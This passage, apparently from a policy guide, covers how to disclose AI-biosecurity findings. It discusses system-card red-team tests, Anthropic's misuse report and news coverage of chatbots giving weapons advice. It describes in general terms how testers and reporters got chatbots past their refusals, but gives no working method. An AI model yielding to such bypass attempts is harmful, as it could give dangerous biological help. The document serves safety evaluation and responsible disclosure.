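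The University of Virginia academic sits on promotion committees and doubts that university laboratories, which build many of these tools, will cooperate. It took years to persuade such committees to value freely shared software, and most would give little credit for a tool that people had to apply to use. Running a controlled service also costs money long after a grant ends. These problems are a serious objection to any voluntary scheme, although funders could meet much of it by paying for the service. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its collection of data and AI tools. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a managed-access framework for American biological data, which it describes as scattered across systems that don't work together.

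*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how restricting access to data could delay the response to an outbreak. Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. If a committee had needed two weeks to approve each laboratory, the delay could have led to more deaths. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this conflict. Governments could suspend the controls during an outbreak, but they would have to recognise it in its first days, when the evidence is weakest.

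### A checklist for authors

1. Write down what you found and who knows about it. Keep the files in one place, and don't paste them into a chatbot or a shared folder.
2. Ask one or two outside specialists whether the finding is real and new. Describe it in general terms until you need to show them more.
3. Check grant conditions, confidentiality agreements and export rules.
4. List everyone who could repair the problem and warn them together. Give them enough detail to find the fault, and agree a publication date.
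5. If the harm could be severe and nobody can repair the fault, brief a government biosecurity office before you go further.
6. Hold back conference talks, slides and preprints until you have settled what to release.
7. Sort the details into those you will print, those you will share on request and those you will not share at all.
8. Find a custodian for the details you will share on request. Agree who can apply, why the custodian may refuse, what happens after a leak, who pays and when the material becomes public. If you can't find a custodian, give a confidential copy to the laboratories that need it for defence.
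9. Write to the journal's editor before you submit. Explain what is missing and offer the reviewers a secure way to see it, so that they don't have to reject the paper for vagueness.
10. Test the repair yourself. If a company has missed the agreed date, ask someone independent whether more delay would protect the public or only the company.
11. Write the ethics statement from your notes on these decisions. Then check the captions, supplementary files and code for anything you cut from the main text.
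12. Write the press release last. Give the date of the tests, what you did not test and whether the fault still exists. Have someone who knows the full findings check it for accuracy, and ask someone who doesn't to tell you what they think it means. If a mistake gets through, correct it the same day. Erasmus Medical Center took about seven months.

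## How AI companies report test results and misuse

AI companies usually publish the results of biological risk tests in a system card when they launch a model, and they publish separate reports on misuse when they choose to. Test results are easier to judge because a company can explain a test almost completely without compromising anyone's privacy, whereas the evidence of misuse consists of customers' private conversations.

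### What a test report should contain

The fullest guide to explaining a test is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which Tegan McCaslin, Luca Righetti and six colleagues wrote with comments from 23 experts in government, non-profits, universities and AI companies. Its 28 items, in six groups, cover benchmarks, in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks.

| Group | What the company should state |
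|---|---|
| Threat | Which ability the test measures and what kind of attacker it concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks that ability; a sample question with its answer |
| Questions and marking | How many questions there were; the form of the answers and how the company scored them; who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked the answers, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If an AI model did, which model, how it worked and whether anyone checked its marks |
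| Model | Which version took the test; which safeguards were on and how hard testers tried to get round them; how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Results | The average or best score; the margin of error and number of runs; scores under other conditions |
| Comparison | If people took the test, who they were, how they scored, and what time and tools they had. If not, why not, and what else gives the score a meaning |
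| Conclusion | The risk level and the evidence for it; what result would have changed it; how the model's performance may soon improve; how long staff had to consider the results; any serious disagreement |

Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the last group is less common. Like the Amazon researchers, McCaslin and colleagues want companies to set their thresholds in advance and register them publicly or with a credible outsider. They also ask how much time staff had to consider the results, because some companies have allowed only days or hours before a launch.

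Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can scrutinise a test properly only if the company earns full marks on every item. The score measures how well the company explains the test, so a bad test could earn full marks if readers could see from the explanation that it was bad.

### How the 2025 reports did

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these because they were among the most detailed reports at the time.

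By their count, at least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and none met the other seven. Explanations of individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's explanation of one test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, but its explanation of another met only 8 of 22. For their best-explained tests, Google met 5 of 19 and Anthropic met 11 of 23.

One example from the study shows how a missing detail can mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its older model o1. It used a version of the test in which the model picks one right answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI said which version it used, but not how that choice might affect the scores. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report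 came out.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers saw a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three others. The comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts had answered the harder version.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the rules they were marking companies against, and the companies had published before those rules existed. However, the researchers marked most tests independently before comparing notes, and they sent the results to the companies for objections.

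### What a company may hold back

STREAM doesn't require companies to publish anything they think could pose a serious security risk. McCaslin and colleagues' examples are detailed information about acquiring weapons, about critical stages of an attack, and details about particular pathogens that aren't widely known. They consulted biosecurity specialists and company staff, and changed or dropped items that these people thought were too sensitive.

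A company that omits a detail for this reason loses no marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This gives outsiders some assurance that the detail was dangerous and not just embarrassing. But readers still have to trust the independent body, and a statement that it has "reviewed" some material may mean very little. A useful statement would also give the body's opinion of the test.

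A company needs to remove little from a sample question before publishing it. The standard's invented example leaves out the pathogen's name and the technical steps but still shows what kind of task the model faced, how many steps are missing, roughly how long they were, and how hard the question was compared with the rest. These details let a reader judge the test without telling an attacker almost anything useful.

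In March 2025, the *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended including one example question with hazardous parts, such as the name of a virus, removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, but Reed and colleagues found no example question in any of the three reports that followed. Fear of spreading hazardous information can't fully explain the omission, since the Forum had suggested how to remove that information. Companies also worry that a published question will end up in a model's training data, but losing one test question out of hundreds would matter little.

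### One system card from September 2026

System cards have grown longer since then. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. But the card's passages on biological misuse still don't fully answer STREAM's questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes a test of how often the model resists attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help. AI attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and OpenAI counted how often the model refused. STREAM was written for tests of what a model can do, but many of its items also apply to this test.

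OpenAI explains some things well. It states that it tested Astra without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through, so the results don't describe the finished product. It compares Astra with two earlier models and gives margins of error. It also says that half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in training Astra, which makes it less likely that the model had learned to recognise the prompts.

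In describing the test, however, OpenAI doesn't say:

- how many prompts it used
- who or what decided whether an answer was unsafe, and whether anyone checked those decisions
- what refusal rate would have delayed the release
- whether an independent body has seen the prompts

It also gives no examples, even redacted ones. The prompts should stay private because they are attempts to get past safeguards, and STREAM allows withholding them if an outsider has seen them. Publishing the other missing facts would not help anyone carry out an attack.

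Part of Astra's lead over older models comes from the design of the test. OpenAI designed the prompts so that its earlier models would fail, and it acknowledges that their lower scores are therefore expected. It also warns that the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a model's scores may differ between system cards.

In a second test, attackers could respond to the model's answers, and OpenAI counted Astra as passing only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is closer to real misuse, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A refusal rate of 99 per cent can therefore sound much safer than it is. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

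OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the card. Within three weeks of the launch, it had corrected some health-related scores after finding a configuration error and removed a chart that it considered confusing. A journalist who quotes a system card should check this list and note the date.

Even a complete account of Astra's safeguards would be hard to compare with a competitor's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

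### Anthropic's account of five cases

Anthropic published a long report on misuse of Claude on 10 September 2026. Most of it covers subjects such as propaganda, fraud and conventional weapons, but one part describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company says the user in each case had bypassed its controls on who may use Claude and where.

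Anthropic is fairly open in the report about what Claude did. In one of the virus cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards had limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, a user drafted a whole grant application in about an hour with a much stronger model. Anthropic doesn't compare these results with what the scientists could have done without Claude, so its estimates of uplift are informed opinions rather than measurements.

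Anthropic also admits to failures. It banned one group's accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. Its safeguards let most of the toxin research through because the company had designed them to keep known weapons away from novices, not to judge new research by experts. These admissions are some of the most believable parts of the report because they reflect badly on the company.

Anthropic replaced some facts with general descriptions, such as "a military research institute". It left out the scientists' names, institutions and countries, explaining that identifying working scientists could expose them to harm. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents and research techniques, but the case studies name several agents and outline some of the work. The company may have meant particular strains and procedures, but readers who took the statement literally would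 think more was withheld than actually was.

An editor could have cut those names without weakening the account of how the users reached Claude or what the safeguards did. But the names helped outside experts test the company's suspicions. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic could have kept most of that benefit by writing "a virus that already causes outbreaks" and sharing the name with a few specialists.

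The report says of the scientists' motives, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, uses stronger wording, saying that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Headlines such as Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* left out this doubt.

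Knowing what the scientists intended might not show whether their work contributed to a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

### How experts read the cases

Gounder reported that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. But Inglesby also said, "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary." No US policy requires companies to check their most capable models for biological risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Inglesby as wanting the public to know that somebody reviews the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

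Koblentz was more cautious about the cases themselves, telling Gounder that it was "not possible to determine" whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications and funding, their institutions' connections, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. A link to a military institute proves little, because the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. Hiding one's identity can be a sign of secret weapons work, but an ordinary scientist in a blocked country would also have to do it to use the best tools. Another specialist, who asked Gounder for anonymity, made the same point.

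Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. This claim goes well beyond the published evidence. Weber may have been drawing on knowledge of particular countries' programmes, but readers can't check that because the published cases don't name any countries.

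Koblentz's reading is the better supported of the two and is close to Anthropic's own. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence of dual-use research by people linked to states of concern, who routinely evade its controls, rather than as a sign that an attack with Claude's help is near.

One warning sign in the fifth case was that the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of certain agents vague in progress reports. That could be concealment, but a careful scientist might do the same to avoid spreading hazardous information.

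It is also hard to tell how typical the five cases are. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many of the 35 it found concerning, as Gounder noted, or how it chose the five cases. The most helpful figure would be the number of accounts its staff investigated and then cleared, which Anthropic could publish without identifying anyone. Suspicion alone is much weaker evidence if investigators clear 95 of every 100 suspicious accounts than if they clear five.

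### Why companies speak up or stay quiet

A company's warning about its product can also advertise it. If scientists in a military laboratory will go to great trouble to use Claude, other scientists may conclude that it is worth paying for. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report, according to the Florida radio station WDBO, and one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that they were resigning over AI safety. Neither fact shows that the company timed the report to help itself, but both are reasons to judge the report's evidence separately from the company's message.

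A company's warnings can also encourage rules that suit that company. Anthropic concludes that the safe way to offer advanced biological help is to check who users are, keep records of their conversations and reserve some abilities for trusted customers. That may well be right, and Weber favours limiting access too. But a large company that runs its models on its own computers can do all this far more easily than a small one, or one that lets people download its models. Anthropic also reported that one group used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse, which makes Claude look safer. It didn't name the model or say whether the model answered.

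A company can't control how others use its warning, however. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the cases alongside comments from Greg Casar, a congressman who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI and objects to relying on companies to block weapons voluntarily. Anthropic is unlikely to have published the report to help that campaign.

Companies may be tempted to withhold troubling findings. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. Other companies may have found no such evidence, never looked for it, or decided not to publish it.

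This makes it unwise to judge companies by how many cases they report, because a company that never looks for cases will have none to report. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, instead grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency, and OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

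### Outside evaluators who can publish

An outside evaluator can reduce the harm from these incentives, but much depends on whether it can publish without the company's permission. If it needs permission, the company can highlight a favourable result and leave out an unfavourable one. In its September system card, for example, Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. Readers can check such a summary only if the evaluator publishes its own account.

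SecureBio publishes independent reports when it thinks public disclosure is appropriate. It gives AI companies only their overall scores on its private tests, withholds the answers and marking details, and forbids the companies to train models on the questions. This stops a company from improving its score by training models for the test and keeps hazardous questions out of circulation. SecureBio reserves the right to refuse to run a test when it thinks the protections against misuse are inadequate.

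Even when an evaluator has the right to publish, the company will reasonably want to check the report for hazardous details and trade secrets, and it could use that check to delete criticism. The evaluator can guard against this by agreeing in advance on the kinds of detail the company may remove, and by telling readers when the company has removed something. Evaluators also face pressure because they depend on companies for continued access to new models.

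Evaluators can do less to check companies' accounts of misuse, because they normally test models and don't read customers' private conversations. Two outside experts read Anthropic's September report before publication, but that is different from examining the evidence behind it. An evaluator could examine a random sample of cases, including some the company had cleared, under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often it agreed with the company. That would show whether the investigators' judgement was sound without revealing who the users were.

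### What state laws require

Anthropic published its report voluntarily, but several states have begun to regulate what the largest AI companies must disclose.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a new leading model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A summary can satisfy the law while leaving out most of the 28 items in STREAM.

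The law lets companies redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions to find out whether a company had hidden a danger or only something embarrassing.

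California also gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition mainly covers actual harm and loss of control over a model, so five cases of suspicious research that led to no known injury would very probably fall outside it. Even reportable incidents reach the public only as anonymous totals, which the office must publish each year from 2027.

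New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows redactions, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. If the auditors can see unredacted documents, they can check whether a company's reasons for withholding something were genuine.

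## How journalists can write the story

Most people never read a system card or a misuse report, so what they know about AI and biological weapons comes largely from the news. A reporter may have a week to make decisions that took the Paraphrase team most of two years, and has no custodian to hold the details that readers shouldn't see.

### Receiving the material

A reporter may not need the dangerous text. If a source says that a company found threatening conversations and told nobody, the evidence is in emails, dates and account records, and the conversations add little. Reporters can ask sources to describe what they have in general terms before sending it.

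If the story depends on a transcript, the newsroom can keep one copy on an encrypted device, away from its shared drives, and list who may read it. The reporter also needs facts that the transcript may not contain, such as whether the source had an ordinary account or a testing account with the safeguards off.

Protecting the source can conflict with getting the fault repaired. A company that receives the exact wording of a conversation can search its records to find out who typed it, which could end the career of an employee or of a paid tester like David Relman. The reporter should agree with the source on how to handle this before contacting the company. An independent evaluator may be willing to look for the same fault and report it under its own name.

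Lawyers may want to keep the transcript after publication in case the company sues. They can hold a sealed copy and set a date for deciding whether to destroy it.

### Asking experts and the company

For its April 2026 investigation, The New York Times showed transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Seven is reasonable for a story that covers several kinds of biology, but each additional reader increases the risk that the material will spread. A newsroom can reduce that risk by giving each expert only the pages in their own field.

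The experts should answer separately, before they hear what the source thinks. They can say whether the chatbot was right, whether a textbook would have supplied the same answer, and what a reader would still need to use it. At least one should be someone who usually doubts that AI adds much to the danger. Reporters should also ask about financial ties. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who supplied several of the transcripts, has been a consultant to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper disclosed this, and also that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

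The reporter should contact the company twice. The first message goes to the safety staff, describes the fault and asks when they can repair it. The second goes to the press office, lists every claim in the story and asks for a reply. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to repair software. AI companies can change some safeguards much faster, so a reporter might start with two weeks and extend the deadline only if the company explains the delay. If nobody can repair the fault, delaying the story does not make it safer, and the reporter can reduce the risk only by leaving out hazardous details.

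If a company says it has already fixed the problem, the reporter can ask when the fix took effect, which versions it covers, and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

### The New York Times investigation

The newspaper had more than a dozen conversations from experts whom AI companies had hired to look for dangers. In them, publicly available chatbots gave advice on making and releasing biological agents. Relman feared that naming one pathogen and giving other specifics could inspire an attack, so the newspaper withheld them at his request. Esvelt withheld some conversations that he thought were too dangerous to share.

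All three companies replied that the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that Esvelt's chats came from an earlier model, that its biologists had found only public information in them, and that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what somebody would need to act.

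A company that says its model's answer is plausible but inadequate is making a claim about biology, which outside experts can check. A company that says the information is already public concedes that it may be correct. If a newer model refuses the request, the company has presumably decided that the older one should not have answered.

The sceptics in the article made the familiar points that chatbots repeat what is on the internet and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could never take apart and put back together, though he worried about experienced people using AI. Others feared that limiting the models would slow drug discovery. The newspaper also reported that there had been only a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970, and that most experts thought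 a catastrophe unlikely. The full article gave a fair picture, but readers who stopped after the opening had read about a scientist so shaken by a chatbot's plan for a massacre that he went for a walk to clear his head.

The story needed the number of conversations, the companies' names and the outside experts' opinions. It also needed the case in which a chatbot refused a request as too dangerous and then carried out much of it anyway, because any reader can see that a safeguard failed.

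The newspaper printed several other details that the story did not need: a particular means of spreading an agent, the kind of place chosen in one plan, the starting point for a new toxin, the pretexts that one tester used, and a way of getting an answer after a refusal. These are ideas, not recipes, but the newspaper also quoted an expert who thought that some of the advice could help skilled attackers. A would-be attacker can learn from that opinion which idea to take seriously.

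The article could have described "ways of spreading infection that one specialist thought realistic" instead of giving the details, and lost very little. The best argument for publishing the details is that readers and politicians ignore vague warnings, and readers arguably needed to see some of the material because the companies had called it harmless. But most readers can't judge whether a plan for spreading a disease is realistic, so the experts' verdicts were better evidence than the plan.

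It would also have been stronger with more facts that wouldn't help an attacker. It gives few dates or model versions for the transcripts, and no count of how often the chatbots refused.

### The Wall Street Journal's report on ChatGPT users

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal published evidence from real users rather than hired experts. It reported that, since the previous summer, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that OpenAI had banned them but had not notified the authorities. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarized the story for the technology site Gizmodo. The Journal's sources were current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

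OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it alerts the police when it judges a threat credible. This supports the claim that it was receiving such questions. The claim that some answers were "deadly accurate" is less secure, because it relies on unnamed "people familiar with the matter" describing the views of experts who had reviewed the exchanges.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal also found that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, so that they wouldn't block health researchers. These may be the most useful parts of the investigation, because they concern decisions the company can defend or change and contain no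 biology.

Employees said that high school students could follow some of the instructions. That describes how clearly the chatbot wrote, but it is little evidence of whether a student could do the laboratory work, which most beginners in Active Site's trial failed at. It is also unclear from the retellings how many of the hundreds of people received a full answer, or why they had asked. Some may have been curious, frightened, writing a novel or testing the product.

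Pearl was sceptical and put "hundreds" in quotation marks. Under the headline, Gizmodo said reliable books were probably more dangerous than AI models for now. That is a useful correction to the idea of a chatbot as a weapon, but it is a guess, since nobody in the story had compared the two. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners did much better on written biology problems with chatbots than with the internet. Pearl also noted that the abilities of today's leading models may later appear in cheap ones that anyone can run without safeguards, which is a good reason to keep watching.

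### How certainty grew in the retelling

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", though the company did not say they meant any harm. Some headlines kept this uncertainty. CBS News used the phrase "possible biological weapons development", and Ortutay (2026), of the Associated Press, wrote under a headline about misuse that "could have supported biological weapons". Small specialist sites can do this too, as Tom's Guide did in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

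Other reports left out the doubt. Engadget wrote that Anthropic had "caught" scientists furthering weapons research. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, at least credited the claim to Anthropic. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, described the research as attempts to build weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* opened by saying that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Alexandrova (2026), in *Anthropic Immediately Blocked Biological Weapons Researchers*, went as far, less than 11 hours after CBS published its careful version. Her headline also made the company's response look more effective than it was, since one of the banned operators had returned within days.

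Anthropic wrote about what the research could be used for, while "efforts to build" describes what the scientists were trying to do. That shift changed the meaning more than the later loss of the word "possible". Volz, in The New York Times, had "possible efforts to build biological weapons" in the headline and "several potential plots" in the first sentence, and "plots" implies that someone intended harm. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* has a similar headline, but the article says plainly that Anthropic was not accusing the scientists of wanting to cause harm.

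A claim doesn't always become more definite when other outlets repeat it. Slashdot, a technology site, summarised Volz's story under the same headline but wrote of "cases" instead of plots, and of research that "could potentially aid" weapons development. Several outlets that overstated the claim seem to have shortened the same announcement, and the qualification was the easiest part to cut. The overstatement probably didn't spread from one outlet to another.

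Other outlets made The Wall Street Journal's findings sound both more and less alarming. The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI employees thought the instructions were simple enough for students to understand, but its headline attributed to the company the claim that students could carry them out. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) called the answers "workable" and listed agents and goals that users had asked about. These details did not help answer its main question, whether OpenAI should have called the police. It did warn that similar requests to other companies' chatbots might have been tests rather than real threats. The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* (2026) made the story milder by describing "researchers and users" who had "tested" the models.

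Official-looking pages can also make a claim seem more certain than it is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor whose entries are machine-written from news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* treats the answers as "verified" and classes the case as an incident that caused harm, although none of the retellings mentions a victim. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and has a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a hurried reader may see only the OECD's name. An earlier entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), leaves the companies' replies out of its summary of the New York Times investigation.

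### Rules that already exist

Journalists have long had rules about describing crimes. Ofcom's *Section three* (2024), part of the code for British broadcasters, forbids describing criminal techniques with "essential details" that could enable a crime, unless the broadcaster has an editorial justification. Because the ban covers only essential details, a programme can report that a crime happened, and roughly how, if it leaves out the part that makes the method work. When Ofcom was drafting the code, Capital Radio complained that a ban on enabling crime was too broad, since a presenter who mentioned a holiday on air might be helping burglars.

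Broadcasters have had little help in interpreting the rule. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2016), the regulator had by then recorded four breaches of this part of the code, all for inciting crime and none for describing a technique. Ofcom judges incitement by a programme's likely effect and does not have to show that it led to a particular crime. That approach suits biological weapons, because nobody could wait for evidence that a programme had led to an attack.

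Older BBC guidance, held in the Discover Leveson archive, asked programme makers to leave out of reconstructions any detail that could make a crime "more effective". This is stricter than Ofcom's rule because it would exclude a detail that improves a skilled person's plan, even if that person could have committed the crime without it.

Advice on covering terrorism is mostly about tone. UNESCO's 2017 handbook *Terrorism and the Media* advises journalists to inform the public without spreading the fear that terrorists want. *Reporting Terrorism* (Chernow, 2015), written for the Ethical Journalism Network, argues that reporters should put such stories in context and challenge myths about terrorists' abilities, rather than ignore the stories or tone them down. It also describes how French television channels' mistakes during the Paris attacks of January 2015 led to official censure and a planned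 lawsuit from a man who said the coverage had put his life at risk.

The best-known guidance on naming attackers comes from No Notoriety, a campaign founded by the parents of a man killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado. It asks news organisations to use a killer's name sparingly, keep it out of headlines and avoid prominent photographs. The name has to be prominent when police need the public's help to find a suspect.

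None of this advice deals with a chatbot as the source of a technique. Ofcom's rules on crime don't mention AI, and UNESCO and No Notoriety wrote their advice before ChatGPT existed. Ofcom judges a programme by the details it contains, but if the programme names a chatbot, viewers can now ask that chatbot for the details left out. The rules also don't cover whether a reporter may coax dangerous text out of a chatbot to prove it can be done.

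### Should a reporter test the chatbot?

The New York Times tried a standard method of bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards, and the chatbot then discussed details of a lethal virus. NBC News ran similar tests in 2025, sent the results to OpenAI and did not publish the wording it used, according to a newspaper story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

Asking an AI model for hazardous information lets a newsroom check a claim without relying on its source, and shows what a member of the public could get. It can also create new dangerous text, and a reporter usually can't assess how dangerous it is. In Britain, collecting information that would be useful to a terrorist can be a crime, though the law accepts journalism as a reasonable excuse.

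For most stories, a reporter can make a plain request that the company's rules forbid and stop as soon as the chatbot begins to comply. That is enough to show whether it refuses. Attempts to defeat the safeguards are better left to a specialist or an outside evaluator, who can tell a correct answer from nonsense and already has somewhere secure to keep it. The newspaper's test used the same virus as Esvelt's 2023 demonstration for White House officials, so readers learned that the weakness had lasted nearly three years, but a virologist could have run the test and reported the same thing.

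### Should the story name the model?

The case for naming the company is strong. Readers learned of a frightening failure but, because of Relman's confidentiality agreement, could not tell which company to hold responsible, so suspicion fell on all of them.

Naming the model is riskier because it can show an attacker which one to use. The New York Times reported that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing dangerous biological questions. That information could help customers and regulators, but also someone looking for a chatbot that will answer such questions. Refusals can improve within weeks, as they did in the Gemini model that Marshall and colleagues retested, so a short delay before naming a version can make the story safer without making it less useful.

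Waiting for a fix doesn't help with a model that people can download, because the developer can't repair the copies they already have. The reporter could name the developer, explain that one of its downloadable models failed, and ask what it will do differently with the next one. The reporter can give the exact version to safety researchers. If the developer denies the failure, the public interest case for naming the version becomes stronger, because outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing which version failed.

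### Should the story report a plot that involved AI?

Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, the information was already available online, and Google said it didn't know enough to comment.

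An arrest like this is news, and leaving AI out would hide a fact that the public should know. But "he used ChatGPT" can mean that the chatbot taught him something essential, or that he asked it something he could have looked up anywhere. Reporters can ask the police what he typed, whether the chatbot answered, and whether the answer was right, then report what the police say without the technical content. They should also say that he was a trained doctor, so readers don't take the case as evidence of what beginners can do. Pearl similarly thinks that a good book would probably also have helped the militants in Nigeria who reportedly took a chatbot's advice on a practical problem.

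The suspect's name can appear once, below the headline and without a prominent photograph. He is entitled to the presumption of innocence. The foreword to Beckett (2016), *Fanning the Flames*, warns that campaigns of fear usually end up demonising a section of society. A story about a doctor and Islamic State could easily demonise people who share only his religion or profession.

A reporter who hears of a plot before the police do must decide quickly whether to tell them. British terrorism law obliges people, including journalists, to give certain information to the police as soon as they reasonably can, according to *Section 12* of the BBC's editorial guidelines. A promise of confidentiality to a source doesn't remove that duty, so the reporter should call a lawyer at once.

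### One paragraph, before and after

Suppose a former employee of a chatbot company gives a newspaper an internal log of conversations about poisons and pathogens. The reporter's first draft begins like this:

> A chatbot used by millions is teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, leaked files reveal. It patiently walked users through a recipe for a toxin deadly enough to empty a city, and experts say the instructions are terrifyingly accurate. The company knew for months and told nobody.

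The log doesn't show that any user was a terrorist. "Experts say" conceals that two toxicologists read ten answers and found serious mistakes in most of them. "Empty a city" is the reporter's own phrase, and it advertises the toxin to the only readers who would welcome the news. The last sentence is false, because the company told the police about one user. After checking, the reporter writes:

> Between March and May, staff at the company flagged 212 conversations in which users asked its chatbot about poisons or pathogens, according to a log that a former employee gave this newspaper. The chatbot refused in 187 cases and answered in 25. At our request, two toxicologists read ten of those answers, chosen at random. They judged three accurate and said mistakes would have made the other seven useless. We do not know why the users asked, and we know of nobody who came to harm. The company says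 it closed the accounts, reported one user to the police and changed its safeguards in June. We have not checked that change. We have left out the names of the substances and the wording of the requests.

The second version is duller, but its claims are harder to refute. A company could dismiss the first by pointing to any one of its errors. To respond to the second, it would have to explain 25 answers, including at least three correct ones.

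The headline could be "Chatbot answered 25 of 212 flagged questions about poisons and germs, company log shows". Readers can see from it that the chatbot did not answer most of the questions and that the figures come from the company. A shorter version could be "Chatbot answered some questions about poisons, log shows". Cutting "some" or "log shows" would repeat the mistake of the September headlines.

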